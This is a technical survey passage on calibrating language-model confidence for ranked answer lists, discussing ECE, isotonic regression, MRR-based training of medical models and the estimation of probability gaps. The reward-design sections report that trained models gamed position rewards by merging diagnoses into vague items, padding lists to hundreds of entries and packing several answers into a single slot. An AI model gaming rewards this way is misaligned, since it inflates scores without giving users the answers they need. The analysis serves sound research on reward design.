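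Checking each position separately can miss errors in the gaps between them. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, define calibration for each position: among questions where the second answer has a score of 0.3, for example, that answer should be right 30% of the time. They stress that medical diagnosis may need reliable probabilities for unlikely conditions as well as for the most likely one. Suppose a model always gives its first answer 60%, and gives its second answer 30% on half of the questions and 10% on the rest. The first answer is right 70% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, or 60% overall, and the second answer is right exactly as often as stated. Both positions are calibrated, but the stated gaps are 30 and 50 points, and the true gap is 40 in both halves.

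*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition that closes this loophole. Among questions with the same $k$ largest probabilities, each of those $k$ answers must be right as often as stated. With $k = 2$, this guarantees that the gap between the top two probabilities is correct, but the questions have to be sorted into a two-dimensional grid of bins. Grouping by the gap alone needs only a single row of bins, but it misses errors that raise both probabilities equally. A model that states 50% and 30% when the true values are 40% and 20% has the right gap, but it understates the chance that neither answer is right by 20 points.

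Most calibration tests look only at the first answer, so they measure neither the order nor the gaps. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) points out that confidence calibration places no constraint on the probabilities of the other answers. The paper also argues that a patient told "disease D, 60%" wants to know how often people given that diagnosis at 60% have D, not how often 60% diagnoses of any disease are right. Pooling every answer on the list into one ECE can hide errors that go in opposite directions. *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations* (2024) shows a recommender system that is fairly well calibrated over all items but overstates the highest probabilities among the items it would recommend. In the middle of the range, recommended and other items have opposite errors, which cancel in the pooled figure. In a ranked list, opposite errors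 in the first and second answers distort the gap between them most.

### Useful order, inflated numbers

Several studies find that models' confidence scores rank their answers usefully but are much too high. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong discrimination and high ECE in open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It audits a system in which three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, discuss an olympiad mathematics problem. Before each turn, every copy privately reports an answer and a confidence, and the most confident copy speaks next.

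Across 23,391 answers, the AUROC was 0.721, so confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But average confidence was 0.790, while accuracy was only 0.518. The ECE was 0.278, and the Brier score was 0.302, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 52% would have given.

Jiang and colleagues then corrected the numbers by isotonic regression, which maps stated confidence to observed accuracy with a step function that never decreases. If equal numbers of answers at 70%, 80% and 90% are right 40%, 36% and 75% of the time, the fit merges the first two groups at 38% and leaves the third at 75%. The correction can create ties but not reverse the order of two answers. They fitted the function on half of the questions, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves.

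| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 | 0.790 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 | 0.580 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 | 0.518 |

Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, divides the log-odds of every confidence by one fitted number. Here that number was 4.35, which turns 90% into about 62%.

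The isotonic repair matters in practice to anyone who sets a threshold. Before the repair, keeping only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 retained 75% of them, of which 59% were correct. After it, the same threshold retained 14%, of which 91% were correct. The ECE of 0.008 makes the calibration look a little better than it is. Jiang and colleagues call that figure partly mechanical, and it rises to between 0.028 and 0.047 with bins of equal size. The improvement in the Brier score doesn't depend on bins. The study could not show whether the repaired numbers would make the system work better, because the researchers never reran the discussions with them.

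The correction also could not add discrimination that was missing. When Google's Gemma 4 31B replaced gpt-oss, the AUROC was 0.537 on biology questions and 0.440 on mathematics, where wrong answers tended to have higher confidence. Isotonic regression still reduced ECE to 0.008 and 0.001, respectively. Using the most confident copy's answer was worse than choosing at random among the valid answers, by 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore poor evidence that confidence is informative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which studies models that interpret the internal states of other models, reports a similar result. With labelled data, standard corrections gave nearly every method a low ECE, and only AUROC still distinguished the methods.

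For ranked lists, the most relevant figure in the audit is probably the one comparing right and wrong answers offered in the same turn. Jiang and colleagues found that the right answer had the higher stated confidence only 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and about a third of the comparisons were ties. The AUROC of 0.721 mixes answers to different problems, and some of it comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. They also trained a separate program to predict which answers were correct. Its AUROC over all answers was 0.806, but it chose speakers no better than stated confidence did, partly because its best clue was the round of discussion, which is the same for every answer on offer. The competing answers came from three copies of a model rather than a single list, but choosing between them is the same kind of task.

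Token probabilities don't necessarily do better. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) used the gap between the two most probable options to predict whether a model's answer was right. For the model Jais, the AUROC was between 0.579 and 0.600. Jais still had a small ECE after temperature scaling, because its confidence on almost every question was close to its average accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found no clear difference between the confidence that models stated in their correct and incorrect answers, which is also evidence against any general rule that confidence ranks answers well.

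### How firm the figures are

Small samples inflate ECE. If a calibrated model has five answers at 50% confidence in a bin, the share that is right can be 40% or 60% but never 50%, and it differs from 50% by 19 points on average. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows more generally that the usual estimate overstates the true error, and that the excess shrinks as the sample grows. Using 100 business-ethics questions and 20 bins, Sun and colleagues found ECE values of 7%, 9% and 14% for three models. With their own test, they could not distinguish any of the three from a perfectly calibrated model.

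Averages can also hide errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.045 for one model on requests in Portuguese, but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of that difference arises because that subset is small.

Comparisons between models raise a further problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that ECE and the Brier score favour the more accurate model whatever its confidence is like. If a model gives every answer confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$, then

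$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

A model that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.30 if it is right 60% of the time. Because accuracy affects ECE, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of open models in three other ways: on questions that both got right or both got wrong, with one model's answers reweighted to match the other's accuracy, and with both models judging the same pool of answers. The model with the better raw ECE stayed ahead under all three in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons, and it fell behind under all three in 10%.

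That is good reason to doubt that a larger model with a lower ECE is better at judging its own reliability, but not to prefer the adjusted ranking when choosing which model's stated confidence to rely on. Suppose one model always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, while another always states 70% and is right 60% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated. If its results are reweighted to 60% accuracy, its ECE becomes 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the other model. The ranking reverses, even though the first model's stated confidence matched its actual accuracy.

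The way researchers ask for confidence can matter as much as which model they ask. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 on mathematics, no better than chance, when it gave its confidence before solving the problem, and 0.791 when it gave its confidence afterwards.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of measurement more strictly. They held constant each model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether it was correct. Then they computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different preceding texts, using five open models on four sets of questions (20 settings).

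| | Average value | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | not reported here | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence has the better AUROC in the first row but the worse one in the second. The signal with the better AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 settings by a margin that chance would not easily explain. The two ECE figures for token probability are almost equal, even though the probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and mostly too high after the full prompt. A correction fitted to one prompt did not work for the other. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt, the rule for marking answers correct, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE.

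The researchers also supplied answers and asked the models for their confidence in each, which comes close to measuring a stated gap. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs and gave the correct one less in 22%. On trivia questions whose answers have several accepted spellings, replacing one correct form with the standard one raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the average difference between correct and wrong answers.

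## How models are trained to write ranked lists

Most language models will write a ranked list when prompted, but few have had much training in it. Medical models in particular are trained mainly on multiple-choice exams. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested how well such models write ranked lists with prompting alone, then used several methods to train a small model to write them. The detailed figures below come from the first version of their paper (September 2025).

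### One question in three formats

The researchers asked models medical questions in three formats: multiple choice, one short answer, and a list of answers. For the list, they told models to give every possible answer "in order from most likely to least likely", without explanations, but didn't ask for probabilities.

The questions came from four multiple-choice test sets and had to be rewritten to work without answer options. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, first judged whether each question would still have one definite answer. It rewrote those that would, keeping the same correct answer, and the researchers dropped the rest. They kept 1,233 of the 1,273 questions in one set, MedQA, but only 2,180 of the 6,150 in another, MedMCQA. The multiple-choice scores therefore come from rather different questions than the scores for single answers and lists, which share the same questions.

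Free text is harder to mark than a multiple-choice letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the study, got 10.9% of single answers right when the wording had to match the answer key exactly, and 49.2% when GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the meaning matched. Under a long set of rules, GPT-4.1 mini had to reject any item that contained several answers or used a vague term such as "infection". The figures below are based on its judgments unless stated otherwise.

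The multiple-choice averages may be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.3% on MedQA but 18.8% on MedMCQA. None of the 15 models the researchers prompted reached 25% on MedMCQA, which is roughly what random guessing among four options would give. A fault in the answer key or the marking seems more likely than a fault in every model. The open-ended MedMCQA questions are based on the same answer key, so their scores may be wrong too.

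### What prompting achieves

When prompted for a list, Gemini 2.5 Pro included the correct answer 68.5% of the time, up from 49.2% when prompted for a single answer. Its lists averaged 3.4 items. Of the 15 models, 13 did better with lists. The researchers conclude that models can often produce the right answer but fail to select it.

Some of that gain is just the benefit of having several tries. The list's MRR, the average of 1 over the correct answer's position, helps to separate the two effects. Let $a$ be the share of lists that contain the correct answer and $f$ the share that have it first. A correct answer lower down adds at most 1/2 to the total, so

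$$\text{MRR} \le f + \frac{a-f}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f \ge 2\,\text{MRR} - a$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 58.9%, so its first answer was right between 49% and 59% of the time, which is at least as good as its single answers. Between 10 and 19 percentage points of its list accuracy come from answers after the first, which are useful to a clinician who will consider the whole list.

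Asking a model to reason before writing the list often lowered its accuracy, sometimes because it failed to give a usable list rather than because it reasoned badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, fell from 62.7% to 26.9%. The average list lengths with and without empty lists imply that only about 44% of its responses contained a usable list. When it did give one, it was right about as often as before.

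### Training by imitation and by reward

All the main training runs started from Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses. A larger Qwen model wrote the examples, with up to 20 attempts per question, and the researchers kept only responses that contained the correct answer, which could be anywhere in a list. This filter removed about a third of the questions. The model being trained therefore saw only lists that contained the right answer, as if the missing mass (the probability that the right answer isn't on the list) were always zero. The examples also didn't show how much more likely the first answer was than the others.

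Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a reward instead of examples. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the training procedure made the responses that scored above their group's average more likely. The researchers tried three rewards for lists:

- The any-position reward is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the list and 0 otherwise.
- The MRR reward is $1/r$ if the correct answer is in position $r$, and 0 if it is missing.
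- The judged MRR reward is the same, except that GPT-4.1 mini decides whether an item matches. The other two rewards compare text.

Responses could also earn a separate reward for marking off their reasoning correctly.

| Training | Multiple choice | Single answer | List accuracy | List MRR | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 33.1% | 2.4 |
| Imitation, multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% | 39.7% | 141.7 |
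| Imitation, lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% | 41.9% | 2.5 |
| Reward, multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% | 33.0% | 2.3 |
| Reward, any position | 22.4% | 19.0% | 56.6% | 40.3% | 5.9 |
| Reward, MRR | 18.2% | 21.9% | 61.6% | 44.9% | 17.0 |
| Reward, judged MRR | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% | 48.7% | 4.5 |
| Reward, multiple choice mixed with MRR lists | 40.0% | 47.9% | 57.3% | 43.8% | 4.9 |

All three list rewards produced higher list accuracy than training models to imitate lists. The judged MRR reward looks best for practical purposes, since models trained with it ranked correct answers higher and kept their lists short. But the same judge, with the same instructions, scored answers in both training and testing. Under exact matching, the plain MRR reward scored higher, with an MRR of 15.8% against 12.2% for the judged reward. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in training and GPT-4.1 mini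 was still the judge in testing, the MRR was 48.0%, so the judged reward's advantage probably doesn't come only from using the same judge for both.

In the first version of the paper, Taveekitworachai and colleagues describe reinforcement fine-tuning as more robust to changes in format than supervised fine-tuning. In the January 2026 revision, they find that supervised fine-tuning gives more stable behaviour and that reinforcement fine-tuning is often more brittle, though how brittle depends strongly on the reward. The revision also makes robustness to format its main measure, with values from 35% to 100% across 15 models.

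Given the older figures, both conclusions could seem reasonable. The model trained to imitate lists kept writing them when asked for a single answer and scored 1.2%, far below every model trained with list rewards. But imitating multiple-choice answers gave good accuracy in every format. The results seem to depend heavily on the format of the training questions. Mixing multiple-choice questions with lists undid most of the damage that the MRR reward did to the other formats, but lowered list accuracy by about 4 points and MRR by about 1 point. The first version describes mixing as "not particularly effective", which seems harsh for a model that has to handle all three formats.

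### What an MRR reward teaches

Let $p_r$ be the probability that the answer in position $r$ is correct, given everything the model can tell from the question. If only one answer can be correct, the expected MRR reward for a list of $K$ answers is

$$E = \sum_{r=1}^{K}\frac{p_r}{r}$$

Suppose a less likely answer, with probability $p$, sits in position $r$, above a more likely one, with probability $q$, in position $s$. Swapping them changes the expected reward by

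$$(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{r}-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

Both factors are positive, so the swap always raises the expected reward. The expected reward is highest when no such swap remains, which means that the answers are in order of probability. The MRR reward therefore trains a model to put its answers in the order that a ranked list is supposed to have.

This training doesn't teach a model to show how much more likely one answer is than the next. For the peaked, intermediate and flat distributions used earlier, with first answers at 94%, 50% and 27%, the best list is the same and has expected rewards of 0.96, 0.69 and 0.54. The expected reward is lowest in the flat case because the model is less likely to be right. Adding "94%" or "27%" after the first answer wouldn't change the reward if the marking ignored the number.

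The gap does affect how much a wrong order lowers the reward. Swapping the first two answers lowers it by half the gap between them, which is 0.455 in the peaked case, 0.15 in the intermediate one and 0.005 in the flat one. Reversing the whole flat list lowers it by only 0.03. Training compares a handful of sampled responses at a time, so noise can easily hide differences this small. The order is therefore likely to be least reliable when the answers are nearly tied.

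The same reasoning applies to any reward that depends only on the correct answer's position and never increases further down the list. *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025), which trains a model to recommend products, gives 1.0 for first place, 0.7 for second or third, 0.5 for fourth or fifth, 0.2 for sixth to tenth and nothing below that. The order of a list trained with a stepped reward like this shows even less about the model's confidence than one trained with MRR, because swapping the second and third items doesn't change the reward.

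The any-position reward is the extreme case. Its expected value is the sum of the answers' probabilities, so their order has no effect. Yet the model that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained on it put correct answers at position 2.1 on average in lists of about six, where random placement would give about 3.5. This is probably because the prompt still asked for an order and the original model could already rank answers to some extent.

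Position rewards also encourage a model to give vague answers or combine several into one item. If the marking accepts "pulmonary embolism or heart attack" as a single item, merging those two diagnoses raises the expected reward from 0.54 to 0.73 in the flat case, but only from 0.96 to 0.98 in the peaked case, so the incentive is greatest when the model is most uncertain. When the researchers removed the judge's rules against such items, the model learned to give vague or grouped answers, and its MRR under the full rules fell from 48.7% to 26.2%. A model trained to give single answers did something similar. Its reward only required the correct answer to appear somewhere in the text, and in many cases it wrote several answers in the space for one.

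### When several answers are valid

The expected reward above assumes that only one answer is right, which is often false in medicine. To see how much this matters, the researchers took 1,149 MedQA questions for which medical experts had listed all the valid answers. They re-marked the lists from the model trained on judged MRR, this time by exact matching.

Under the original key, 233 lists contained the correct answer. Another 43 were marked wrong but contained an answer the experts accepted, which raises the share of lists with a valid answer from 20% to 24%.

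Of the 233 lists, 133 contained every valid answer, but 78 of those were for questions with only one valid answer. For questions with more than one, 55 of the 155 lists (35%) were complete. Exact matching misses synonyms, so it understates the true figure, but the reward does little to encourage complete lists. MRR counts only the first correct answer, so a list with three valid treatments scores no higher than a list with one. A later section covers rewards that credit each correct answer and its confidence.

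### Lists of several hundred answers

Adding one more answer to the end of a list of $K$ changes the expected MRR reward by

$$\frac{p_{K+1}}{K+1} \ge 0$$

An extra answer can therefore never lower the reward, even if it repeats an earlier one. But the possible gain is small. If the first four answers leave 15% of the probability unlisted, all further answers together can add at most 0.15/5, or 0.03, to the expected reward. Under the any-position reward, they could add up to 0.15.

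The researchers repeated the training with five other starting models, and some of the lists grew enormously.

| Starting model | Items, any-position reward | Items, MRR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 808 | 735 |
| Qwen3 4B | 801 | 6 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 831 | 814 |
| m1 7B | 773 | 719 |
| AlphaMed 7B | 5 | 5 |

In the runs with more than 700 items, responses averaged about 7,200 to 8,200 tokens, at or near the usual limit of 8,192. Most of these lists probably ended because the model reached the limit. The researchers suspect that the models were repeating items and had become less likely to produce the token that ends a response.

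The reward alone can't explain how long the lists get. It doesn't penalize long lists, but five of the twelve runs still stayed below 20 items, and the model that imitated multiple-choice answers averaged 142 items without receiving a list reward. The researchers suggest that AlphaMed's lists stayed short because it had trained on multiple-choice questions first. But m1 had also trained on multiple-choice questions, by imitation, and its lists still grew past 700 items.

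Long lists make accuracy figures misleading. With the any-position reward, Qwen3 4B's list accuracy rose from 53.0% to 71.6%, which the paper describes as competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.5%. But Qwen3 4B used 801 items, compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.4. Qwen3 4B's MRR barely changed, from 40.5% to 40.6%, so nearly all the added correct answers must have been far down the list, where a clinician would be unlikely to see them.

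A developer could fix the length of the list. *Rank-GRPO* (2025), a method for training recommender systems, penalizes a model for stopping before the requested number of items and for every item beyond it. This prevents overly long lists, but the length then depends on the request and doesn't show how uncertain the model is.

### Charging for each answer

Another option is to subtract a fixed cost $c$ for every item. The expected reward becomes

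$$\sum_{r=1}^{K}\left(\frac{p_r}{r}-c\right)$$

When the answers are ordered from most to least likely, $p_r/r$ falls at every step, so the best policy is to keep the $r$-th answer only if $p_r/r$ exceeds $c$. Suppose $c$ is 0.05 and the probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Dividing each probability by its position gives 0.50, 0.10, 0.033 and 0.0125, so the model should list two answers. If four answers have a probability of 0.25 each, the values are 0.25, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.0625, so the model should list all four.

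The length of the list now limits the gap between the first and second answers. A fourth answer is worth listing only if its probability is above 20%. The three answers before it must be at least as likely, so the first has less than 40% and the second more than 20%, which puts the gap under 20 points. The same argument limits the gap to 55 points in a list of three and 80 in a list of two. No list can have five items, because the fifth answer would need more than 25%, and the fifth most likely answer can never have more than 20%.

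These are all upper limits on the gap, so a list's length can't establish that the first answer is well ahead. The model gives just one answer in the peaked case, where it is confident, but also when twelve diagnoses have about 8% each, because the first is worth listing (0.083 is more than 0.05) and the second is not (0.042). A reader could easily mistake a model with no idea which diagnosis is right for one that is nearly certain.

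Taveekitworachai and colleagues used a different penalty. They multiplied the reward by

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-\lambda(L-1)\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the number of items and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a list of two keeps 70% of its reward, a list of three keeps 40%, and a list of five or more earns nothing. Under the MRR reward, two answers are better than one when

$$(1-\lambda)\left(p_1+\frac{p_2}{2}\right) > p_1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{2\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

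At $\lambda = 0.1$ the second answer has to be at least 22% as likely as the first, and at 0.3 it has to be 86% as likely. From one third upwards it would have to be at least as likely as the first, so a second answer never raises the expected reward, and longer lists do worse still. The best lengths for the three distributions are:

| Distribution | Cost of 0.05 per item | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
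|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The researchers tested five values of $\lambda$ on Qwen2.5 7B with the MRR reward, and the lists shrank much as the formula predicts.

| $\lambda$ | Items per list | List accuracy | List MRR | Single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.71 | 55.0% | 41.6% | 34.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 36.0% | 33.4% | 47.2% |
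| 0.3 | 1.16 | 28.6% | 27.7% | 48.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 26.0% | 26.0% | 46.3% |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 27.4% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 46.1% |

(The unpenalized run averaged 4.7 items, whereas the main experiment with the same model and reward averaged 17, so list length may vary a good deal from run to run.)

The paper treats the drop in list accuracy as an inherent trade-off between length and performance. Some loss is unavoidable, but penalties this strong would make even an ideal model give only one answer in most cases. A weaker penalty might do better. At $\lambda = 0.02$, the best list lengths for the three distributions would be one, four and four, but the study didn't test any values between 0 and 0.1.

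The model trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ scored 26% when asked for a list and 46% when asked for a single answer to the same questions, even though its lists nearly always contained just one answer. Under exact matching, the two scores were almost equal, at 11.9% and 11.2%. The judge had different instructions for the two formats, and the list responses were only about ten tokens long, which left no room for reasoning. Either difference could explain the gap, so part of the apparent damage from the penalty may not come from losing alternatives.

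With the any-position reward, the researchers tried only $\lambda = 0.3$, on four of the other starting models. Average length fell to 1.2–1.4 items, even for the three models that had been writing more than 770. List accuracy fell from 57–66% to 27–34%. Length would be informative if the models gave second answers only on questions they were unsure about, but these averages can't show whether they did.

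The best list length under this penalty would depend only on the ratios between the answers' probabilities, so dividing all of them by ten would leave it unchanged, unlike with a fixed penalty per item. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an ideal model would list a single answer only if that answer were at least 4.5 times as likely as any other. The answer could still have a probability of only 5% if the remaining probability were spread over enough unlikely alternatives.

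### The average position of the correct answer

Taveekitworachai and colleagues treat the average position of the correct answer as a sign of calibration, but they count only the lists that contain that answer. This average is 1.7 for both models X and Y from the previous section, although X is perfectly calibrated and Y is overconfident in its first answers by 40 points.

The study's results show this too. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the correct answer's average position was a perfect 1.00, because the lists had almost no second answers. The correct answer was missing from 74% of the lists. After further training on multiple choice, AlphaMed had an average position of 1.08, but only 3.6% of its lists contained the correct answer.

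When models reason first, the correct answer's average position often moves closer to the top of the list. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it moved from 1.39 to 1.17, but the lists also shrank from 2.9 items to 1.9, and accuracy fell from 53.8% to 24.4%. The researchers also suggest that reasoning makes models more confident in ranking a known answer higher. But a shorter list has fewer low positions for the correct answer to occupy, so the average can improve without any change in confidence.

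The correct answer's average position measures ranking if the reader compares it with the length of the list. In a list of $L$ items, random order would put the correct answer at position $(L+1)/2$ on average, which is about 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists and 9 for the lists from the model trained on the MRR reward. The observed averages were 1.4 and 2.1, so both models clearly put more likely answers nearer the top.

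## Estimating the gaps from token probabilities and repeated answers

A ranked list leaves out the probability of each answer. A developer can try to estimate these probabilities from the model's token probabilities, from its answers when asked the same question many times, or from many ranked lists.

### Token probabilities

The most direct method is to multiply the token probabilities of each candidate answer. The product is the probability of only one exact wording, which can badly distort the gap between answers. Suppose a model gives a lung clot 50%, split into 30% for "pulmonary embolism", 15% for "PE" and 5% for "a clot in the lung". It gives a heart attack 30%, split into 20% for "heart attack" and 10% for "myocardial infarction". The true gap is 20 points. Comparing "pulmonary embolism" with "heart attack" gives a gap of 10 points, and comparing "PE" with "heart attack" puts the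 heart attack ahead by 5.

A separate problem is that long answers get low probabilities whether or not they are right, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating confidence on sets of questions whose average answer lengths ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens. If each token had a probability of 99%, answers of those two lengths would get probabilities of 5.6% and about 3 in 100 billion. One method the paper tested multiplies confidences token by token, and its scores fell towards zero for both right and wrong answers.

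Averaging per token corrects for length but can remove a real gap between answers. Suppose the first answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the second has four with probabilities of 0.3, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The products are 0.54 and 0.29, but the geometric mean per token is 0.73 for both.

Option labels avoid both problems. The developer lists the candidates as A, B, C and D, asks for a single letter, and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. If $s_i$ is the model's raw score for letter $i$, then

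$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With letters as labels, each answer is one token long, but this leaves no room for missing mass, and the probabilities can depend on which letter each answer gets. Suppose a model would give three answers 50%, 30% and 20%, except that it doubles the weight of whichever answer is labelled A. If the first answer is labelled A, the first two get 67% and 20%. If the second is labelled A, they get 38% and 46%, which reverses their order. Averaging over three orders, so that each answer is labelled A once, gives 49% and 30%, close to the original 50% and 30%, but takes three runs.

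In *AudioJev*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in a model that answers questions about sound recordings. They trained it on each question in two orders, with a penalty whenever an answer's probability differed between them. On MMAR, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, reordering the options still changed the model's answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% without the paired training. On average, about 9 percentage points of probability moved between answers. If it all moved from the first answer to the second, the gap between them would shrink by 18 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions about sounds, the answer changed in only 0.6% of cases.

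The order of the answer options affects text models too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29.

### Token probabilities after reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, its answer distribution is an average over all the reasoning traces it might have written:

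$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} p(\text{trace} \mid \text{question})\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, trace})$$

Suppose half of these traces conclude that the patient has a clot, 30% a heart attack and 20% pneumonia, and the model then gives 99% to whatever the trace concluded. Across all traces, the answer distribution is roughly 50%, 30% and 20%. But someone who reads the token probabilities after a single trace will see a gap of nearly 99 points between the top two answers, and in half of the runs the top answer won't be a clot.

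*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme version of this in models that read both images and text. The researchers had a model reason and answer, then do both again with everything it had already written still in view. The first answer was meaningfully uncertain, but after one more round the answer's probability was close to 100%. They argue that an ordinary reasoning trace has the same effect to a lesser degree, even if it never states the answer explicitly.

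According to *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), reasoning before answering made models more confident in both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for wrong answers, which makes the extra confidence more of a problem.

Not every reasoning model behaves this way. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 considered several options, and their probabilities stayed spread out. The researchers suspect that training explains the difference but could not test this, because the companies do not disclose how they trained the models. Many instruction-tuned models with no reasoning training also put nearly all the probability on one option.

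Even for Qwen3, a high token probability may not mean that an answer is more likely to be right. Althoubi fitted a formula that combines six signals to predict whether an answer is right. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the answer's token probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi concludes that greater confidence in the answer token predicts a wrong answer when this model reasons. That conclusion may be too strong, because a signal's weight also depends on how much the signal overlaps with the other five. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative in both modes.

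### Repeated answers and their sampling error

Using each answer's share of repeated runs avoids the problem with single traces, because each run produces a new trace. This method needs only the model's text output, which is sometimes all a commercial provider makes available.

The difficulty is the number of runs. Score each run as +1 if it gives the first answer, −1 if it gives the second and 0 otherwise. The average score is the estimated gap. Its true value is $p_1 - p_2$, and the average squared score is $p_1 + p_2$, so with $n$ runs the standard error is

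$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

If a model gives one answer 50% of the time and another 30%, the standard error of the estimated gap is 28 percentage points with 10 runs and 9 with 100. With 10 runs, the standard error is larger than the true gap of 20 points, and the second answer comes out ahead about 18% of the time and ties with the first another 11%. With 100 runs, it ties or comes out ahead about 1% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 300 runs.

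Ten runs are enough for a rougher judgement, and they easily distinguish the peaked distribution used earlier from the flat one. The peaked distribution has a gap of 91 points with a standard error of 12, while the flat one has a gap of 1 point with a standard error of 23. But an answer with a probability of 3% fails to appear in 74% of batches of ten, so the lower part of a ranked list would often have no estimates.

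The sampling temperature also affects the gap, because values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens. If the answers are single tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 61%, 26% and 13%. The gap between the top two grows from 20 points to 35, although the model hasn't changed. Althoubi sampled at 0.6, whereas Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

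### Do the shares match accuracy?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the share of samples that give the most common answer matches how often that answer is right. They sampled 50 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. They ran more than 650 experiments, covering many models, two sets of trivia questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even with fewer than a billion parameters. This is surprising because nobody trained them to get these shares right.

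The researchers offer an explanation based on how models are trained. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of the majority answer slightly less likely on those questions would improve the model's predictions of text. Training rewards such improvements, so a well-trained model should already include this correction. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would improve its predictions. The explanation depends on the assumption that training makes these corrections, which is plausible only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers would be distributed.

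A model that has to work through a problem usually can't do that, so the theory doesn't predict calibration after reasoning. In the experiments, base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. In such cases the sampled gap is too small.

Models with further training were often overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, was significantly miscalibrated.

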